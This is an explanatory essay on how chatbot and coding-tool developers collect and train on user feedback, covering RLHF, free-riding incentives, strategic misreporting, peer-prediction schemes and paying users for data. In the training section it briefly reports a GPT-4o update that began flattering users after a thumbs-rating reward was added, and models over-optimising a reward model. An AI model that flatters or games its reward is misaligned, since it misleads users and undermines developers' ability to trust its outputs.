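# User feedback as a source of improvement for AI models, and the incentives of unpaid contributors

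## How users' reactions reach a deployed model

User feedback is anything an AI model's users reveal to its developer, intentionally or not, about the quality of the model's answers. Companies that make chatbots and coding assistants use it to find faults and train later versions. Most of the people who provide it are unpaid.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the chatbot answers 1923. The user types "No, 1923 is when they started building it. It opened in 1932", then presses the thumbs-down button under the answer. The developer now has two signals about the mistake, the typed correction and the rating, and they travel by different routes.

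In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products and found that the usual design is an up-or-down vote, often followed by a list of preset reasons, a box for free text, or both. Some products have a separate form for reporting legal problems. When a user votes, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's account before using it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI also attaches the whole conversation to a vote, even when the user has opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

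Unless the user also clicked thumbs up or down, which sends the conversation along with the rating, the developer may train on a typed correction only where the user's settings allow. The correction then has to be found among a great many other messages. No staff could read so many chats, so another language model sorts them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort follow-up messages into new requests, further attempts at the same request that contain feedback, bare repetitions of the same prompt, and praise. The message about the bridge would count as a further attempt with feedback.

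### Clicks, words and behaviour

The thumbs-down is *explicit feedback*, a deliberate judgement that a user gives through a control made for it. Hearts, report forms and votes between two answers shown side by side are also explicit feedback. The correction is *in-conversation feedback*, as are complaints, rephrasings and praise in a user's next message. Researchers often call this "implicit" or "naturally occurring" feedback. A *behavioural signal* is something a user does without meaning to judge anything. If the chatbot had given the right date and the user had pasted it into an essay, the pasting would have been a behavioural signal.

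Search engines and recommender systems have learned for decades from what people click, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recounts, but a chatbot's answer contains few links and its readers seldom follow them. Developers therefore look for other behavioural signals, such as copying an answer or sharing it with friends, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers. Such data cost nothing to label but are hard to interpret. Someone who copies an answer probably found it useful, but many who don't copy it may also have got what they needed. People also copy factual answers into their documents but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they liked it, so a developer who only counted copies would undervalue good conversation.

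Coding assistants get clearer signals from what users do. Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a vast record of acceptances and rejections that users produce simply by working. ChatGPT gets a rougher signal of this kind when users switch models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists these switches among the signals that train its router, the component that decides which model should handle a request.

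A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest of these reactions to interpret, but most answers never receive one. A typed correction can contain far more information, including the right answer, but it needs interpreting. Users' behaviour provides the most data, but it is also the most ambiguous of the three.

### What a developer can do with feedback

The simplest use of user feedback is to find faults after a release. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began reporting that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company at first had trouble telling these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug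 that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. The third instructed the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic credited the users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It fixed all three problems by changing the software and settings around the model, without retraining it.

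Developers can also use complaints to test new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a set of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI gives the new model the same prompts and checks its responses with an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether an answer is acceptable or which of two answers is better. This judge can search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a narrower check for whether the new model repeats the error that the user flagged. In the bridge example, this means asking the question again and checking whether the new model also answers 1923. The set contains only errors that somebody noticed, and OpenAI warns that the error rate is much higher than in ordinary use because the set consists of old failures. It is therefore most useful for comparing model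 versions.

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives live users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups in a large enough trial should come from the versions and not from the sort of people in each group. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

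Makers of coding tools rely on users' behaviour instead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* measures progress by how often programmers accept suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep. The second measure is useful because a programmer can accept a line and delete it a moment later. For Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. All of these measures show what users liked or kept, not whether the answer was correct. An A/B test reveals correctness only as far as users can judge it.

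### How feedback becomes training

Training a model on feedback changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already respond to users' questions. Second, the developer collects people's judgements and trains a *reward model* to predict them. Third, the developer trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

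A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, its prediction of how people would judge that answer. Developers need one because reinforcement learning produces an enormous number of fresh answers that no person has seen, and people could not rate them all as they appear. The standard training material is pairs. A person sees two answers to one prompt, say "1932" and "1923", and picks the better. If the reward model gives these answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, a common formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between them into a probability that a person prefers A:

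$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives about an 82% chance that the person picks A. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the person picked A and about 1.70 if they picked B. If they picked B, the procedure adjusts the reward model's weights to narrow or reverse the gap. Over many pairs, the scores come to reflect what people tend to choose. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer instead of comparing two, but the developer can also train a reward model on these ratings to predict the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up.

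In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In practice there are several scores. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' liking and other qualities, and how much each signal counts affects the model's behaviour. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. A reward model is at best an approximation of what people want, so a language model trained too hard against it will drift towards answers that score well but serve people badly, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. A common precaution is a penalty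 that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

Some behavioural signals need no reward model, because the user's act can itself be the score. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified example from Cursor Tab. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

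$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to suggest an edit when the programmer has at least a one-in-four chance of wanting it, and otherwise to stay out of the way. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion.

A developer can also train directly on answers. The simplest method is imitation, in which the developer selects answers that users approved, or rewrites ones they rejected, and trains the model to reproduce that text word by word. Reinforcement learning works on the answer as a whole and teaches the model which of several answers is better and, as Lambert points out, which kinds of answer to avoid.

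Jin and colleagues take an approach between these. They give the model its own unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up, have it write a revision, and pair the revision with the original, marking the revision as preferred. They train the model on such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which does not use reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. This method uses the formula above but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely the model in training is to write an answer than a frozen copy of that model is. When a request has no follow-up to learn from, they generate 64 candidate answers, have a reward model rank them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and pair the best with the worst.

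In the bridge example, a reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn only that someone disliked this sort of answer. A rewrite would contain the year 1932, but had the user been wrong, it would contain the user's mistake. Jin and colleagues discard any revision that their reward model scores below the original, which should catch harmful follow-ups but may well miss a wrong date stated confidently.

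### Users compared with paid annotators

Much of the human judgement in training comes from annotators, whom a developer or its contractor pays to write and compare answers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists users and crowd workers on the same line of its data sources, although the two groups work under very different conditions.

Developers pay for each judgement an annotator makes, so the volume of annotation depends on the budget, whereas user feedback grows with use of the product. Developers still have to pay to store, filter and interpret this feedback, but users spend their own time making the judgements, without pay.

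Annotators usually work to written criteria. They may have to rank accuracy above style, for instance, or mark down needlessly long answers. Users click a thumb icon without such criteria. One user may click thumbs-down because a date is wrong and another because the tone is irritating, but the developer can't tell these clicks apart unless the users also fill in a feedback form.

Users know their own goals better than annotators do, but they may be less able to tell whether an answer is correct. A user knows what they wanted and why, and can tell whether the code ran or the letter suited its recipient. Annotators mostly see isolated prompts outside any real situation, and Jin and colleagues argue that their ratings therefore reflect the opinions of annotators in unnatural settings more than the goals of real users. But a developer can hire a physician to judge medical answers, while people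 often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. The user in the example knew when the bridge opened, but one who didn't could have thanked the chatbot for the wrong date, 1923.

Annotators are also more accountable than users. An employer can mix in questions with known answers, compare one annotator's ratings with another's, and stop paying for careless work. Users have no obligation to the developer, and once a company has separated a rating from the account behind it, as Anthropic does, it has little way to check whether that person is usually right. Annotators have weaknesses too, including a wage that may reward speed, but a developer can at least correct them.

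### Why the model does not change at once

After the correction, the chatbot will probably reply that the user is right and the bridge opened in 1932. It takes the whole conversation as input each time it replies, and that input now includes the correction. The model's weights haven't changed, so another user who asks the same question a minute later may well get 1923. Some products also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, but these affect only that user's chats.

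Weights change during training, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, and training uses large collections of data. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down would barely change the result, and it might be a mistake or a joke. Developers pool reactions, remove personal details and discard what they can't interpret. GitHub, for example, uses LLM judges to filter ambiguous samples from the training data for its edit suggestions. After training, the new model must pass tests, which at OpenAI include mathematics and coding problems, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations and a final A/B test. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. The pace has since picked up, with OpenAI updating ChatGPT's GPT-5.6 models on August 6, 2026 and releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Even so, a user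 who complains today is helping to improve a later version.

Cursor is the exception. It needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version of Tab to users and collect the data for the next training step, and it can release an improved Composer about every five hours. It works this quickly because its form of reinforcement learning works best on reactions to the version in training, and reactions to older versions soon become less useful. Even at this speed, the company learns from users in aggregate. Each Composer cycle draws on billions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is so noisy that only large batches produce progress. One programmer's rejected edit may influence the next version within the day, but the effect is far too small for that programmer to notice.

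## Theory: why a user may not give feedback, or not give it honestly

One programmer's rejected edit has no noticeable effect on the next version of Cursor, but rejecting it takes no extra effort. Pressing a thumbs-down or writing a report takes a few seconds, and a user who expects so little in return may not bother. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes two obstacles to collecting opinions. The first is that forming and reporting an opinion takes effort, yet the information benefits only other people, so too few people report. The second is that those who do report may not be honest.

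### The contribution game

Suppose a user loses $c$ by reporting an error, and the resulting improvement is worth $b$ to each of the product's $n$ users, including the one who reported the error. That user gains only if $b > c$, but the users as a group gain if $nb > c$.

Suppose the report takes 10 seconds to write and the fix saves each of 1,000,000 users 0.001 seconds on average. The average is this small because most users will never ask the question that went wrong. Together, all the users save 1,000 seconds, which is 100 times as long as the report took to write, but its author spends 10 seconds and saves only 0.001. A self-interested user doesn't file the report, because doing so loses them 9.999 seconds no matter how many others report.

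So nobody reports, although everyone would be better off if everyone did. If each of the million users reported one such error, and all the errors were different, each user would spend 10 seconds and save 1,000 seconds. In practice the ten-thousandth complaint about bad arithmetic adds very little, but the saving could be far below 1,000 seconds and still exceed the 10 seconds spent. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it, a *public good*. Enjoying it while leaving the work to others is *free riding*.

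These figures are too high, because they assume that every report leads to a fix. Suppose that only one in ten does, and that the report's author has an even chance of still using the product when the fix arrives. The author's expected gain falls to 0.00005 seconds. The delay matters less for the users as a group, since new users replace the ones who leave. For the group, the report is still worth 100 seconds, ten times as long as it takes to write. But if fewer than one report in a hundred led to a fix, reporting would be a waste of time even for someone who cared about all the other users as much as themselves. An altruist who suspects that nobody reads the reports therefore has a good reason to stay silent too. A developer can persuade this person to report by showing that it acts on reports, but that would not persuade a selfish user.

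The value of a fix also varies between people. A programmer who runs into the same bug forty times a day may save hours if it is fixed, which far outweighs the effort of reporting it. Many of the people who complained about Claude Code in March 2026 were probably in this position, since they ran into the faults in their daily work. The game predicts many reports about faults that hurt some users badly, but very few about faults that slightly annoy everybody.

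### Corrections that pay for themselves

A correction typed into the chat avoids the problem because the user benefits immediately. If ten seconds of typing saves five minutes of rewriting, the user will type the correction even if the developer discards it, and any use in training is a by-product. A thumbs-down gives the user no such benefit, because it goes to the developer and doesn't change the answer on the screen.

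This works only when the user needs the chatbot to get the answer right. The user who already knew that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 gains from correcting the chatbot if it is about to write a paragraph around the date. If they asked out of curiosity, or to test the chatbot, they gain nothing. Users also have more reason to complain than to praise, because a satisfied user can take the answer and leave. We would therefore expect in-conversation feedback to be more common than ratings, and to consist mostly of complaints even where most answers are good. A developer who judged quality by the balance of complaints and praise would underestimate the product.

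Behavioural signals avoid the problem altogether, since users produce them at no extra cost.

### Why anyone rates at all

Taken literally, the game predicts that no ordinary user will ever press a thumbs-up, but some chatbot users do rate answers. Miller and colleagues mention that in a large sample from 1999, eBay users left feedback on more than half of all transactions, despite the incentive to free ride. eBay is a favourable case for feedback, because the rater has just dealt with a particular person who may rate them in return. *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment on the programming forum Stack Overflow, points out that economists have long puzzled over what sustains this kind of giving.

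The obvious repair is to add a term, $w$, for whatever the user gets from the act itself. It might be the pleasure of helping, the relief of complaining, or habit. With a probability $p$ that the report leads to an improvement the author will live to use, the author now reports if

$$w + pb > c$$

and since $pb$ is practically zero for most users, the choice comes down to whether $w$ exceeds $c$.

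The repaired model has a testable consequence, even though one can explain any behaviour by inventing a suitable $w$. The people who rate will be those with strong feelings or a taste for rating, and they need not be the people whose reports would help most. This produces *selection bias*, the error caused when those who respond differ from those who don't. A developer can bring in less motivated people by making feedback easier to give, which is presumably why rating usually takes a single click. The developer can also offer a reward, but this risks weakening the goodwill that made people rate for nothing.

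### Reserving the better model for contributors

Street lighting is a public good because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and nobody can exclude people who didn't pay. A chatbot roughly meets the first condition, apart from the computing power each answer uses. It doesn't meet the second, since its owner can charge for access or close an account. The owner also keeps part of the benefit, for instance through subscriptions. Some people who would help their neighbours may be less willing to help a company, which would lower $w$.

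But private ownership gives the owner a reason to solve the problem. The report in the example was worth 1,000 seconds to users. If the company could turn 2% of this value into revenue, it would collect the equivalent of 20 seconds, twice the time the report took its author. The company could therefore gain by buying the report, whereas no single user could.

It could also shut out free riders by giving contributors a better model. The theory comes from *federated learning*, in which several organisations or devices train a shared model together. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, assume that each participant has a fixed cost per data point and values accuracy, which rises with the amount of data but by less with each added point. A participant working alone collects data until another point would cost more than the added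 accuracy is worth. If everyone instead receives a model trained on everyone's data, only the participant with the lowest costs collects any, and it collects no more than it would have alone. The others collect nothing because the shared model already uses at least as much data as they would have collected alone. Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic free-riding".

The proposed remedy, *accuracy shaping*, needs no payments. A participant who contributes no more data than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. For each additional data point, it gets an increase in accuracy worth slightly more than the cost of collecting that point, until its model is as accurate as the full model.

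Their formulas make it easy to work out an example. Let accuracy with $m$ data points be $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{m}$, and let each of ten participants pay 0.001, in the same units as accuracy, for every point:

| | Points collected by all ten | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full model regardless | 100 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy shaping | about 2,610 | about 0.91 |

Under accuracy shaping, all ten get the full model, so the organiser never has to carry out the threat. But each has spent about 0.26 on data, leaving a net benefit of 0.65, exactly what each would have had alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. The scheme turns the whole gain from cooperation into more data, and they argue that the gain passes to the model's final users, such as people who buy safer self-driving cars.

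This argument doesn't apply to chatbots, because the people who rate a chatbot are its final users. They also could not have trained one alone. A company that pushed the scheme to its limit would demand so much feedback that the chatbot was barely worth using. It could ask for less, but it would still need to check the feedback, because users who must click to keep the better model will do so whether or not they have read the answer. The theory treats all data points as equally valuable, though Karimireddy and colleagues concede that a real scheme would have to guard against fake ones.

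*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) objects to a different assumption, that a rise in accuracy from 48% to 49% is worth as much as one from 98% to 99%. Its scheme drops that assumption and adds payments to the accuracy rewards. Participants who contribute no more data than they would have collected alone still get a model no better than one they could have trained themselves. The organiser can produce this weaker model by adding noise to the good one. A chatbot company that did this would deliberately make its product worse for most of its customers.

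### Leaving data in a trained model

A user also contributes by letting a company keep data it already has. *The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for the customers of a mobile operator that has trained language models on their records. European law allows the customers to demand that their data be deleted. The operator must then remove the data's influence from the model, which takes computing time and makes the model less accurate. Each customer weighs the privacy they would regain, the payment they would get for each unit of data left in place, and the accuracy the model would lose from everyone's deletions combined. A free rider regains privacy by having their own data deleted and hopes that the other customers leave theirs in, so that the model stays accurate.

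The operator in this model announces a price and raises it step by step, and customers decide at each price how much data to leave. The operator never has to find out how much anyone values privacy. In simulations, the combined benefit to customers and operator was at least 99% of what it would have been if the operator had known everyone's preferences and offered each customer a personal price. The figure dropped to 61% when customers offered more data than the operator wanted, because a single price is a poor way to choose among customers who value their privacy differently.

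Han and colleagues simulated ten customers with equal amounts of data, who reacted to the current price without looking ahead and knew how deletion would affect accuracy. The customers who cared most about accuracy left 73% of their data in place, and those who cared least left 75%, although Han and colleagues expected the first group to be the natural contributors and credit the payments with reducing free riding. As they note, accuracy had little weight compared with privacy at the settings they chose. The simulations therefore test the pricing scheme much better than they test free riding. With a million customers instead of ten, accuracy would weigh even less in each decision. A chatbot user who switches off training on their chats makes a similar choice, but without being offered payment to leave it on.

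### Misreporting to steer the model

Miller and colleagues write that people may not rate honestly because they want to be nice, fear retaliation, have a conflict of interest or worry about how they look. These reasons matter most when people rate other people, and probably matter less when an anonymous user rates a chatbot. But a user may also misreport to influence how the product changes.

Suppose five users want a chatbot's answers at lengths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on some scale, and the company must pick one length for all of them. If it takes the average, honest reports give 4. The user who wants 6 can report 10, which moves the average closer to 6, to 4.8. The user who wants 2 can respond by reporting 0, and soon the outcome depends on who exaggerates most. If the company instead takes the median, the middle one of the five reports, it gets 4 whether the user who wants 6 reports 6 or 10.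 This user can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from 6. A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting is called *strategyproof*.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings leave less room for exaggeration than a numerical scale because users can't indicate how strongly they feel. But a user can still mark down a good answer to push the model towards a style they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that reward models trained on comparisons from people with different tastes behave like a Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn points for each rival ranked below them. Voters in such elections can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last, even if they don't think it is the worst candidate.

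*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) shows how a labeler can exploit existing training methods. One example has two labelers and two abstract qualities, which might be brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the method picks A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. The first labeler's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's drops from 0.5 to zero. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

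However, resisting manipulation can reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, or a fifth with five labelers. Their proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case, the voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and in the second, both options may be useless. The median in the example avoided this problem only because the options lay along a single line and every user preferred lengths closer to their own ideal.

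Their own method restores the median by also assuming, roughly, that the model can vary each quality independently of the others. It estimates every labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate that fits the data. This makes the method approximately strategyproof, because the most a labeler can gain by lying halves when each labeler supplies four times as many comparisons. But as more labelers join, the method keeps its guarantee of quality only if the number of comparisons from each grows roughly with the square of the number of labelers. A small panel might supply that many, but a chatbot's users could not, since most would give one rating or none.

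Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, partly because they set aside the difficulty of estimating preferences from limited data. If people vote separately on how the model should answer each question, and only the direction of the vote counts, nobody can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons approaches such a vote as labelers' choices become perfectly consistent, provided the training questions match those the model is later asked.

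The drawback is that strength of feeling no longer counts. An almost indifferent majority can override a minority who care a great deal, and in theory there is no limit to the resulting loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for a version in which the model answers each question as a randomly drawn person would wish, using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four datasets, because the extreme pattern did not arise. But user ratings fit the theory less well than these datasets do. Users choose which answers to rate, so the rated questions may not be typical of those people ask. Someone who rates a hundred answers may also have a hundred times as much influence as someone who rates one.

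The contribution game suggests that most developers needn't worry much about a single user who lies. If one honest rating among a million changes the model too little to be worth ten seconds of effort, the same is true of one dishonest rating. Lying to steer the model makes sense only for someone with unusual influence, such as a member of a small panel, a person with many accounts or an organised group. Public sites where anyone can vote on models are an obvious target. Feedback given in conversation is further protected because a user who gives the chatbot a false correction spoils their own answer.

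### Paying for honest answers

If a company pays for ratings to overcome free riding, it gives raters a new reason to be dishonest, because the quickest way to earn the money is to click at random. Test items with known answers help only on questions of fact. For questions of taste, *peer prediction* compares each rater's report with another rater's.

Paying raters to agree with each other doesn't work, as Miller and colleagues show with an example. Half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a poor one gives 45% of them a good experience. A rater who has just had a bad experience suspects the product is poor, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one. If the company pays her for agreeing with the next rater, she will report a good experience.

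Under peer prediction, the company instead converts her report into a forecast of the next rater's report. If she reports a bad experience, the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next report will be good. If she reports a good one, the forecast gives 71%. The company then scores her on the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to what the next rater actually reported. Given what she knows, the truth earns her an expected score of

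$$0.54\ln(0.54) + 0.46\ln(0.46) \approx -0.69$$

and the lie earns

$$0.54\ln(0.71) + 0.46\ln(0.29) \approx -0.75.$$

She does better by telling the truth, and she doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself as long as she trusts the company to do it.

This holds only if she expects the next rater to be honest. If all the raters agree to report good experiences whatever happens, each scores $\ln(0.71)$, or about −0.34, which is higher than they would score by being honest. The company must also know the 50%, 85% and 45% figures in advance, which it rarely would for a new model.

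Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for this knowledge by also asking each respondent to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. Suppose 30% of users say a chatbot's answers are too long, when respondents had predicted 20%. "Too long" then scores well even though most people disagree. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who finds the answers too long will expect the crowd to underestimate how many agree. Answering honestly therefore offers the best expected score, even to those who believe they are in the minority. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not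 exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the idea to the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carl compares C and A. If Ana prefers A, she has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she should think Ben is more likely to prefer C to B than Carl is to prefer C to A. The scheme pays her a bonus if she and Ben both choose the first answer in their pairs or both choose the second, and charges her a penalty if she and Carl do the same. She therefore has the best chance of a profit if she reports her real preference. Each person compares only one pair, but the company must arrange for the pairs to overlap, which can require up to six times as many comparisons.

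All these schemes assume that raters start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, identifies this assumption as the biggest barrier to practical use. The schemes also need a reward that raters want, though it need not be money. Miller and colleagues point out that points and privileges motivate people on many websites.

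A paid panel can come reasonably close to these conditions. Its manager can show the same answers to several people, explain the scoring, and make it hard for them to confer. Chatbot users mostly have conversations that nobody else has seen, and a company would invade their privacy by showing these to strangers for comparison. Prelec's method would also require users who don't even click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to estimate what other users think. And if agreement earns a reward, anyone who can open two accounts can collect it by giving the same feedback from both.

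## The case for treating user data as paid work

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies should pay for user data because producing it is work. It reasons that user data is productive, since machine learning depends on examples of what people do, but free access to a service doesn't reward users for effort or quality, so they supply too little useful data. Payment, or an organisation that bargains for users, would correct this, according to the paper. It contrasts this view, "data as labor", with "data as capital", which treats data as a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whichever company collects it. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, which the paper says might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers.

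One argument for paying users is about efficiency, that payment would improve AI enough to justify the expense. Another is about fairness, that users deserve a share of the money companies make from their data. Either could be true without the other. If users already gave companies all the data they needed, paying them would improve nothing, but they might still be owed money. And a company might profit from buying experts' corrections even if it owed the experts nothing beforehand.

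### What one user's data is worth

Few people dispute that user data is valuable in bulk. The usual objection to paying users for it is that one more person's data adds almost nothing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar point about AI training when he said that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter" (quoted in the Data Leverage Blog).

One user's data can add almost nothing to a model even when many users' data together adds a lot. On the accuracy curve from the federated learning example, $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{m}$, 10,000 users who supply one data point each produce an accuracy of 0.93. If one user leaves, accuracy falls by about 0.000001, so a user who negotiates alone can threaten to take away only that much. If 9,900 leave, it falls to 0.75. If a company paid each user for the accuracy it would lost if that user alone left, its payments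 would cover a total of only 0.01 of accuracy, although the last 9,900 users together added 0.18.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reply that the value of extra data falls steeply only while the task stays the same. More data lets machine learning take on harder tasks that it couldn't learn from a few examples. If those tasks are also worth more, the value of extra data may fall slowly or even rise. This is a good argument for collecting new kinds of data, but it gives little reason to value the millionth thumbs-up on an ordinary answer.

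*A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) applies the point to current chatbots. Larger training sets have reduced the effect of any one person on a model's general abilities. But companies now sell these models for so many specialised purposes that a user may be one of perhaps ten people who can judge an answer in some field. That user's corrections could be worth a lot, especially for testing a model, which takes far fewer examples than training one.

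### Free access as payment

Users already receive a service in return for their data, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues concede that the benefit is enormous. They object that it doesn't depend on what each user contributes. Someone who carefully corrects a machine translation gets the same translation service as someone who never does. Companies then either hire annotators who lack the context or coax knowledgeable users into helping for free.

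This reply supports the efficiency claim but not the fairness claim. If a free chatbot is worth hundreds of dollars a year to a user whose data is worth one dollar, the company does not seem to be cheating that user. The objection is weaker for subscribers, who pay for the service and may also supply training data.

*Is Data Labor?* (Jonker, 2024) offers a different basis for the fairness claim. Jonker accepts that most data contributions don't fit the everyday idea of work, which involves effort and has an important place in a person's life. Pressing a thumbs-up button, for instance, takes little effort. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary by the 2018 group, raises the same difficulty with the question of how a "minimum data wage" would apply to work that people enjoy. But labour law also exists because workers usually bargain from a weaker position than employers, and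 Jonker argues that users are in a similar position with internet platforms. His argument supports laws that help users organise more strongly than it supports paying them for clicks.

It also applies less strongly to chatbots than to social networks. Jonker stresses that leaving a platform is often hard, for example because a user's friends are there. *A Short Guide* points out that chatbot users can usually export their conversations as text and move to a competitor. Companies may make switching harder by adding memory features that work only in their own products.

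### Too little data, or too much

The claim that users supply too little data rests partly on *monopsony*, a market in which one or a few buyers can hold down the price. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The amount of work people did changed by a much smaller percentage than their pay, which means a buyer can cut pay and lose little work. They estimated an even weaker response among active members of a Microsoft programme that gives loyalty points for Bing searches.

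But the same evidence weakens the efficiency claim. If people supply nearly as much data at a low price as at a high one, low prices don't cause much of a shortage. They mainly move money from users to companies, which is a problem of fairness. Effort and quality might respond more strongly to price than the number of searches does, but these estimates don't measure either.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) argues the opposite about supply, that low prices lead people to share too much data because one person's data also reveals things about others. Economists call such an effect on people outside a transaction an *externality*.

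In an example based on their formulas, Adam and Beth are very similar, with a correlation of 0.9 between their characteristics. For each unit of information a company learns about either of them, it gains $1 and that person loses $2 in privacy. Since the loss is twice the gain, neither should sell. But if Adam sells, the company learns 0.405 units about Beth from his data, which costs her $0.81. Selling her own data would raise this to 0.627 units and cost her another $0.44, so she will accept $0.44 for it. She would have demanded $1 if Adam had kept his data private. Adam reasons the same way. The company pays $0.89 in total for information worth $1.25 to it, and each user ends up $0.81 worse off, even after payment.

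The low price in this example depends partly on what Adam and Beth expect each other to do, so it doesn't show that they care little about privacy. If each expected the other to refuse, both would turn down the $0.44 and neither would lose anything. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer both users towards selling, but an organisation representing users could try to steer them towards refusing.

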